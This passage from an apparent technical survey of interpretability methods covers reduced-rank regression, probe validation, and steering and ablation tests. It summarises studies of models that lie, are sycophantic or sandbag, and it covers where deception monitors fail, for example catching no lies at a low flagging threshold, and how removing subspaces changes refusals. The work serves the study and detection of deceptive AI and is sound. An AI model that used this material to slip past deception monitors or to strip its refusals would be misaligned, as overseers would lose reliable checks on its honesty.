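| One trait, ten times | the same | 12.5 | 20% |
| One trait, ten times | separate | 10.25 | 2% |

Reduced-rank regression (RRR) puts whatever the outcomes have in common into its first component. If the outcomes share a trait and have separate measurement errors, that component contains almost none of the errors, but if they share only a measurement error, the component tracks that error.

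Errors that the activations can't predict do less damage, because they make the estimate noisier without adding a false component. Averaging ten grades with independent errors of variance 1 reduces the error variance to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.55, and adding more grades can't bring it below 0.5.

### A second measurement of the same behaviour

The most direct test is to measure the behaviour again with a method that doesn't share the first one's error. Suppose a second judge grades the same ten traits with the same amount of noise but no preference for length. The squared correlation between the component's scores and the blend of grades falls from 0.78 with the first judge to 0.14 with the second. The second judge's noise can't explain the fall, because a component fitted to that judge's own grades would reach 0.50.

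The second measurement could come from people or from a different model with a different rubric. But two model judges may both prefer long replies, and then their agreement is weak evidence that a component tracks the behaviour. If the second judge instead has an unrelated bias of the same size, averaging the two sets of grades cuts length's share of the first component from 71% to 28%, and the second judge's bias accounts for another 28%.

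Some behaviours can be measured without a judge. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy by asking a model science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the prompt included a biography of a user with relevant expertise who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as sycophantic if the model switched to the user's answer. No one has to rate the tone of the text, so a judge's preference for long replies can't affect the label. However, this measure is narrower and misses other kinds of sycophancy, such as praise for a bad poem.

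The best direction for sycophancy can depend on how sycophancy is measured. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five sycophancy data sets with Llama 3.2-3B. The data sets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within a group but poorly between groups. The two groups may contain different behaviours that share a name, or different styles of data. Each test set had only 22 to 40 examples, so single comparisons are unreliable, but Mahadik and Skapars report similar findings with an 8-billion-parameter model.

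### Matched controls

When a second measurement isn't available, a researcher can hold the suspected cue constant. In the ten-trait example, the R² for the component's blend falls from 0.78 overall to 0.50 among replies of equal length. The remaining 0.50 comes from the traits. If it had fallen to zero, length would have explained all of the original 0.78.

Yao and colleagues' study of rhetorical questions shows why it is worth checking whether a direction tracks text length. Their probes for Twitter and Reddit questions transferred between the two data sets but picked out different texts, and they report that the directions from the two data sets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Among the Reddit texts, the top 1% on the Reddit difference-in-means direction averaged 188.8 tokens, compared with 126.4 for the top 1% on the Twitter direction and 58.5 for the whole data set.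 One of the texts that the Twitter direction ranked highest contained genuine requests for information. However, the top 1% is only about ten texts, and long arguments may contain more rhetorical questions. Comparing texts of equal length would help to show whether the directions track length itself or rhetorical questions.

Wording can be as misleading as length. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied lies about knowledge, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does. The data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. Of the 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B, 125 were denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

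Al Zami and colleagues built detection directions by asking models to play deceptive and honest roles and subtracting the mean activations. When they added roles that pretend not to know things, the direction ranked these lies better. To find out why, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama. On these replies, the three main role-based directions scored no better than random directions could in Llama and Qwen, and only reached the edge of the random range in Gemma. One direction exceeded that range in Mistral. The directions had therefore mostly tracked the wording of the denials.

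The researchers also built a direction using the same wording for lies and honest denials from the start. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denials after both sets and took the difference between the sets' mean activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. The questions still differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. With more closely matched questions, that figure fell to 86%, and a new direction built from them met all 11 criteria set beforehand.

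A stricter control reverses the link between the cue and the behaviour. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each probe first scored the answers after the prompts that had produced them, so the false answers could be identified from the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. A separate test of compliance used sums with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction.

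The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
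| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All six probes perform well with the original prompts. In the compliance test, however, the first five tended to score wrong answers that followed instructions as more truthful than right answers that did not. von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this by including training examples in which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. Its perfect compliance score is therefore expected. The score of 0.976 with the same prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

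Controls rule out only the cues that someone thought to test. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on compliance and on two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. Some of these results also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a character as instructed. A probe for intent to deceive could reasonably produce a different result.

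Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes can rely on spurious correlations and lack selectivity. Their method offers one way to look for unknown cues. It rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations without losing performance, and a researcher can then read the texts that produced them. If all the texts with positive weights were long, or all about medicine, the researcher would know which control to run next.

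Matching can remove too much when the cue is part of the behaviour. A longer reply has more room for flattery, so removing everything that correlates with length may also remove some real flattery. The results with and without the control give a range for how well the component tracks the behaviour.

### Leaving out whole behaviours

RRR promises components that several behaviours share, and this claim needs its own test. With ten graded behaviours, a leave-one-behaviour-out test works as follows:

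1. Remove one behaviour's column from Y, along with any prompts written to elicit that behaviour.
2. Choose the components from the other nine behaviours.
3. Keep the directions fixed, and fit only the weights that turn their scores into a prediction of the omitted grade.
4. Test this prediction on new prompt families, and compare it with the same number of principal components and of random directions.
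5. Repeat for each behaviour.

Using the same judge for every trait can produce a false success here too. In the ten-trait example, the traits are unrelated, but the first component from nine of them predicts the grade for the tenth with an R² of about 0.08, because that grade also depends partly on length. If an unbiased judge grades the omitted trait, the R² is zero. The test is therefore much more informative when a different judge grades the omitted behaviour.

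Ying and colleagues ran this kind of test on probes, training on one kind of truth or lie and testing on the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth worked well on one another's data. On sycophantic lies, they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to act as a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

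A probe trained on all the data sets together performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of data fails to find it. They also raise the possibility that a joint probe just adds up several specific directions. Its success on the kinds of lie in its training data doesn't show that it will detect other kinds, and they caution that a broadly trained detector may still miss new types of deception.

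Chat training seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer. Their measure is a cosine similarity between two probes, weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data:

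w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on those data explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This supports comparing probes by their scores as well as their directions. However, researchers can't use the correlation to predict poor transfer in advance, because it requires a probe already trained on the new kind of data.

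Mahadik and Skapars tested whether probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. For each of several harmful and harmless roles, they averaged a model's activations over many replies. They then ran PCA on the averages and trained probes on the top three components. For deception, these probes usually transferred to other data sets better than probes trained on the full activations. When the components came from roles for both behaviours, transfer between deception and sycophancy also improved, most of all where it had been poor. However, neither behaviour was fully held out in that test, because roles for both had been used to compute the components.

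### New situations

New prompts can still closely resemble the ones a probe was trained on. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about capital cities perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, and proposes testing it on a different format of deception.

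More varied training data can help probes generalise. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the failures of deception probes in Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. After training on a wider range of writing styles, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This result covers only changes in style, and probes might still fail when the motive for lying or the model's role is new.

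The choice of components also matters. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them in three other settings. In the first two, the model had committed insider trading, and it reported on the trading in one and answered a question about it in the other. In the third, sandbagging, the model deliberately underperformed on a test. The table gives the AUROC of probes on the full activations and on two selections from the top 100 principal components of the role-play data.

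| Components used | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activation dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 or 14 that worked best in the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Nearly every method did well in the other insider-trading setting. The last row is an upper limit, since choosing those components required labels from the new setting, but it shows that a probe trained on role-play could have done much better with the right subspace. The components with the most variance fell well short of that limit. Those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests that the best predictors of the training labels were partly specific to role-play. An outcome-targeted method selects components on much the same basis, so it could also pick ones that are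 specific to the training setting. The experiment used one model and one source of training data.

### A preference vector across personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) combine several of these tests in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B a choice between two tasks and recorded which one the model carried out. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained a ridge probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt, and called its weights the preference vector.

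The probe's predictions correlated with utilities from an independent set of choices over new tasks, at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left each of 14 topics out of training in turn, the correlations were 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen. Probes on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse, and the gap was wider on the omitted topics. The second set of choices used the same procedure as the first, so it tests for luck and memorised tasks more than for flaws in the measurement.

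The mix of tasks affected the direction. The 6,000 tasks came from five sources, and Gilg and colleagues refitted everything leaving out one source at a time. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed, correlating with the original utilities at 0.931 or higher, but the cosine similarity between the new and original directions ranged from 0.705 to 0.959.

The more demanding test kept the tasks the same but changed the preferences. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. If the assistant's probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its correlation with the evil persona's preferences should be about as low. Applied to activations from the evil persona, the probe correlated at +0.243 with that persona's preferences. In all pairings of seven personas, the probe from one persona predicted another's preferences better than the first persona's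 own preferences did.

Gilg and colleagues also compared harmful and benign versions of the same tasks. Under the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the benign ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher, while the text-embedding probe still scored them lower. This is good evidence that the vector follows something other than a task's topic.

The transfer is limited, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences. Transfer was essentially zero in both directions between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that was fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to be sadistic. The information may still be present after such a failure. Leask and Al Moubayed found that poor transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version is sometimes due in part to a simple transformation of the activation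 space. Fitting that transformation might then restore the probe.

### Narrow components for narrow tasks

A component that works in only one setting can still be useful there. For example, a company that wants to predict when its customer-service model will refuse a request doesn't need a direction that captures refusal in general. A component that relies partly on the request's topic may work well, as long as the prompts, the model and the definition of refusal stay the same.

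Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, defend this approach for deception. A single probe for every type of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by up to 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is optimistic, but tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable if the type is known beforehand. The instruction prompts used to create the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend that organisations define the threats they care about and match probes to them, but such probes offer little protection against threats that nobody has defined.

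Narrow monitors also need a threshold that still works in deployment, which AUROC doesn't test. On the lies about knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that one probe at the middle layer of Llama usually scored the lies above honest answers. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the lies. Even when they set the threshold separately for each data set, to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of six detectors caught at least half of the lies in any model.

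Conditions can also change after a monitor is in place. If the company tells its model to write shorter replies, a flattery score that rises with length will fall even if the model flatters as much as before. To detect this mismatch, people or a judge that played no part in the fitting can regularly grade a small random sample of live replies.

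## Does changing a predictive component change the behaviour?

A component can predict a behaviour across graders and prompt families without influencing it, because prediction requires only a stable association. A component that predicts flattery may cause it, if later layers use the component to produce a more flattering reply. It may instead be a consequence of the flattery, as when activations are averaged over a reply that is already flattering. Or the component and the flattery may have a common cause.

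By-products are the hardest case to recognise. Suppose a stated opinion in the prompt raises activation dimensions x1 and x2 by one unit each, but later layers respond only to x2. Both predict flattery equally well, and ridge regression gives them equal weights, but x1 is a by-product, and raising it on its own has no effect. More data from ordinary runs can't separate the two because they always move together, so the researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. Taking activations from the end of the prompt rules out consequences of the reply, but not by-products.

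In practice too, a direction that predicts a behaviour may fail to control it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes errors on medical questions that a probe could detect but that adding a fixed direction did not correct. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). Erasing the concept from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The direction overlapped with computation that the model needed for the task, so changing it could not affect only the errors.

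### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers use three main interventions. Each changes the activation h at a chosen layer and lets the later layers run as usual. In the formulas, u is a direction of length one.

Adding a direction u to an activation h replaces h with h + αu, where α is the strength. For example, the activation (5, 0) has a score of 3 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding twice the direction gives (6.2, 1.6), which has a score of 5.

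Removing a projection replaces h with h − u(uᵀh). This sets the score uᵀh to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8), then (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4). For a subspace, the formula is h − BBᵀh, where the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. But if scores usually lie between 8 and 12, zero is an extreme value, and setting the score to its average of 10 is a fairer test.

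Swapping takes the score from another run. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, for example without and with a stated opinion, and replaces the base activation with

h_b + u(uᵀh_s − uᵀh_b).

If the source activation is (1, 8), its score is 7, and the base activation (5, 0) becomes (7.4, 3.2). The new score is one the model actually produced, although it may never occur together with the rest of the base activation.

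| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding u | Later layers respond to u, though the model may not normally use it | Later layers may ignore u, or the step may be too small |
| Removing u | The model relied on something along u, or the removal damaged its output in general | The same information may be available in other directions |
| Swapping the score on u | A realistic change in the score can alter the behaviour, possibly by an unusual route | u may only record the difference between the prompts |

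The researcher also has to measure fluency and some unrelated behaviours to check whether changing the component has damaged the model generally. If the model stops flattering because it can no longer write sentences, we learn little about flattery.

### When a filter has no effect

A null result can also come from moving the activation in the wrong direction. In the earlier two-class example, the filter that best detected flattery was (1, −0.8), while the activations of the two classes differed along the pattern (1, 0). Suppose later layers respond to x1 + 1.25·x2. Adding the filter to the activation changes this sum by 1 − 1 = 0, while adding the pattern changes it by 1. A researcher who tested only the filter would wrongly conclude that the activation difference between flattering and other replies has no effect.

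The filter can also be the better choice. If later layers respond to x1 − 0.8·x2, a step of length one along the filter changes the output by 1.28, compared with 1 for the pattern. Whether the filter or the pattern works better depends on the later layers, and the data used to fit the component contain no direct information about them.

The columns of U in reduced rank regression are filters, so the same problem applies to its components. The matching patterns are the columns of A = ΣU(UᵀΣU)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. A swap can then use

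h_b + AUᵀ(h_s − h_b).

This swap gives the base run the source run's score on every component, but moves the activation the way it normally moves when those scores change. If neither this swap nor the one along the filter changes the behaviour, there is much stronger evidence that the component doesn't influence it. Even then, other directions may carry the same information, or an earlier layer may already have determined the behaviour.

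### Steering works on average and fails on many prompts

Adding the same vector to every activation raises every score on the direction by the same amount, but the effect on behaviour is far less uniform. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured this effect for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a preference for immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. Braun tested each behaviour with questions that had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour.

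For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference in means from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 and added it while the model answered 500 new questions. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Braun subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer matching the behaviour, and recorded how much steering changed this difference. The average effect was positive, but steering made the matching answer less likely for about a third of questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For some of the six least steerable behaviours, even the average effect was negative with certain training prompts.

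Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours were easier to steer. One was how well the two classes separated along the steering direction, which Braun measured as

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two classes and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. The other predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences of individual pairs. When pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long.

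Braun also measured separation along the directions found by a logistic probe and linear discriminant analysis. Along these directions, activations separated with little or no overlap even for the least steerable behaviours, as expected with only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. A high detection score on training data is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour can be steered, but overlap along the difference in means is a useful warning that steering may fail.

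Better agreement between pairs did not make steering more effective when Braun changed the training prompts. Prompts with an instruction and no answer token produced such consistent differences that, for most behaviours, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. But none of the seven prompt types consistently steered better than the others. Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction that works for every prompt. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and from choices between two answer tokens.

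The added vector can depend on the activation instead of being fixed. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* constructs a toy classification problem that no fixed vector can solve, and adds a low-rank linear function of the activation. This function worked better than a fixed vector when the required change was complex, but needed more data when the change was simple. The comparison did not include language models.

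### Removing subspaces, and a fair random control

A component that several behaviours share should affect all of them when a researcher removes it. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, a paper at an ICML workshop, tested this mainly with five kinds of request that models refuse: harmful, copyright, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They built a subspace for each kind as follows:

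1. Write 100 requests, and present each one with an instruction to comply and with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly.
2. Subtract one last-token activation from the other, and centre the differences.
3. Run PCA on the differences and keep the top two components.

They then removed the subspace for one kind of request while the model processed new requests of every kind. They measured the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". The table gives the average size of the change in this difference.

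| Model | Same kind of request | Other kinds | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing the subspace for one kind of request affected other kinds almost as much. Some effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly changed the model's preference on harmful and sexually explicit ones, but removing either of those subspaces had much less effect on deceptive requests. Effects tended to be large when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one lay close to directions that tracked the model's decision to refuse or comply. Overlap alone only weakly predicted the size of the effect, with a correlation of about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

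Much of this spillover may occur because all five subspaces include a common direction for refusing, so that removing any of them affects every kind of request. Sharma and colleagues took out the directions most closely related to the decision before measuring overlap, but for the removals they used the original subspaces, which still contained those directions. They also report similar patterns within a sycophancy data set, but the main experiments concern types of refusal and don't show that removing a refusal subspace changes sycophancy.

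The learned subspaces had 147 to 319 times the effect of random ones, but the changes being compared differed in size. In 4,096 dimensions, a random two-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.05% of an activation's squared length. Removing a learned subspace probably changes the activation far more, because the learned subspaces capture large differences between activations. Swaps are unequal in the same way, because two runs barely differ along a random direction.

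A fair random control must match the size of the fitted direction's change, and how to match it depends on the intervention. When adding directions, a researcher can give the fitted and random directions equal length or, as Sadeghi and Becker did, set their strengths so that they disturb unrelated text equally. When removing a direction, the researcher can draw a random one from the span of the leading principal components, with its variance matched to that of the fitted direction. For a swap, the researcher can move the activation the same distance along a random direction. The control needs many random directions because some have an effect by chance. With 99 random directions, a fitted direction that has a larger effect than all of them has a p-value of 0.01.

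Two interventions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may still disturb it unequally on the task. Another useful control is a direction fitted to shuffled grades, because it comes from the same fitting procedure and so has the same bias towards high-variance directions.

### Steps that leave the usual region

Moving an activation along even a well-chosen direction can produce an activation that the model never produces by itself. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

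A straight line between the average activations for two days cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would lie only 0.22 from the centre, far from the average for any day. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve, which they call a manifold, through the averages and compared the straight and curved routes between each pair of days. They replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each route and recorded the probabilities of the answers.

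Along the curve, probability moved in order from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's ordinary output distributions better than straight-line distances did:

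| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These concepts have a known order and a single correct answer to each question, which makes a curve easy to fit. It is unknown whether degrees of flattery also lie along a curve. Researchers running a steering test should start with small steps and check that scores stay within their ordinary range. If a large step produces odd text, the step size may be the cause, and the component may still affect behaviour at ordinary values.

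### Selecting directions by the model's own sensitivity

All these tests examine the effect of a direction chosen by correlation. A researcher can instead choose a direction by its effect, most simply with the Jacobian J, a matrix of how fast each output logit changes as each number in the activation increases. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by about Jv.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used it to work out how much a step raises the probability of words that express a concept. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be a list with a one for each word that expresses the concept and a zero for every other word. The rise in the concept's total probability is approximately

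σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in p. Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the step changes the output at all. Responsiveness is low when the concept's words are very improbable or already almost certain. Alignment measures whether the step favours those words over others.

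Suppose a step raises the logits of the concept's words by one per unit of length and leaves all other logits unchanged. If those words have a total probability of q, the formula reduces to q(1 − q). Their probability initially rises by 0.16 per unit of length when q is 0.2, but by only about 0.01 when q is 0.01. The same step can therefore have a clear effect on one prompt and almost none on another.

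Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of a direction by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, and alignment varied between contexts. This could explain some of the cases in which Braun's steering backfired. Sadeghi and Becker's results are consistent with this account. They steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer.

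To find directions with high capacity, Shafran and Geva use the matrix

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) is the table with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The capacity of v is the square root of vᵀGv, so the top eigenvectors of G are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The calculation resembles the average gradient outer product, except that the gradients come from the language model's own later layers instead of from a fitted predictor. Sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. The median effective number, measured by the participation ratio, was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. The difference in means had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38% more.

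A high-capacity direction isn't necessarily relevant to flattery, since the output may be just as sensitive to formatting. Shafran and Geva therefore combined the two criteria by training linear probes only within high-capacity subspaces. These "causal probes" improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by about 3%. The formula is an approximation for small steps, and it needs a list of words that express the concept, which is easy to write for a place name but much harder for an attitude that a model can convey in many ways.

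### Learned swaps and dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses directions by the results of swaps. For a single direction, it works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of base and source prompts that call for different answers.
2. Swap the score on a trial direction from the source run into the base run.
3. Measure how probable the source prompt's answer has become.
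4. Adjust the direction to make that answer more probable, and repeat.
5. Test the final direction on new pairs.

Makelov and colleagues objected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a successful swap can create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. For example, an activation might have two dimensions, x1 and x2. The source prompt raises x1 by one unit, but x1 is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on later layers. Later layers do respond to x2, but it is dormant, meaning its value is the same in both runs. Swapping either dimension alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Swapping the score on the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5), and the half-unit rise in x2 changes the output. A researcher might conclude that this direction carries the concept, although neither dimension does so in the ordinary runs.

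Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, later addressed part of the dispute by comparing the effect of each learned swap with that of an untrained swap of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that when perpendicular directions together span the whole activation, the effects of swapping each one add up, at least approximately, to the effect of swapping all of it. In the example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5 and (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −0.5, so swapping the whole activation has no effect. A learned direction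 can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in most of their experiments, which covered 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last layer and last token, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. DAS with its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source answer, exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the full effect, the median difference was within 3%.

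In earlier layers of six small models, swapping only the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. When the models had to judge a film review, for example, swapping the whole activation at the verb in the eleventh layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, while swapping only the DAS direction had 86%. Keeping the later layers' attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess across all the places, so much of the excess came from the swap changing how strongly later tokens attended to the altered token.

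There were also 4,300 places where the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole swap did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. These match the pattern that Makelov and colleagues described, though most of the effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their test doesn't settle how to interpret such places. A direction that works is useful for controlling the output whether or not the model normally uses it. But the whole swap is the better reference for finding out how the model produces flattery, and it requires only one more run per pair of prompts.
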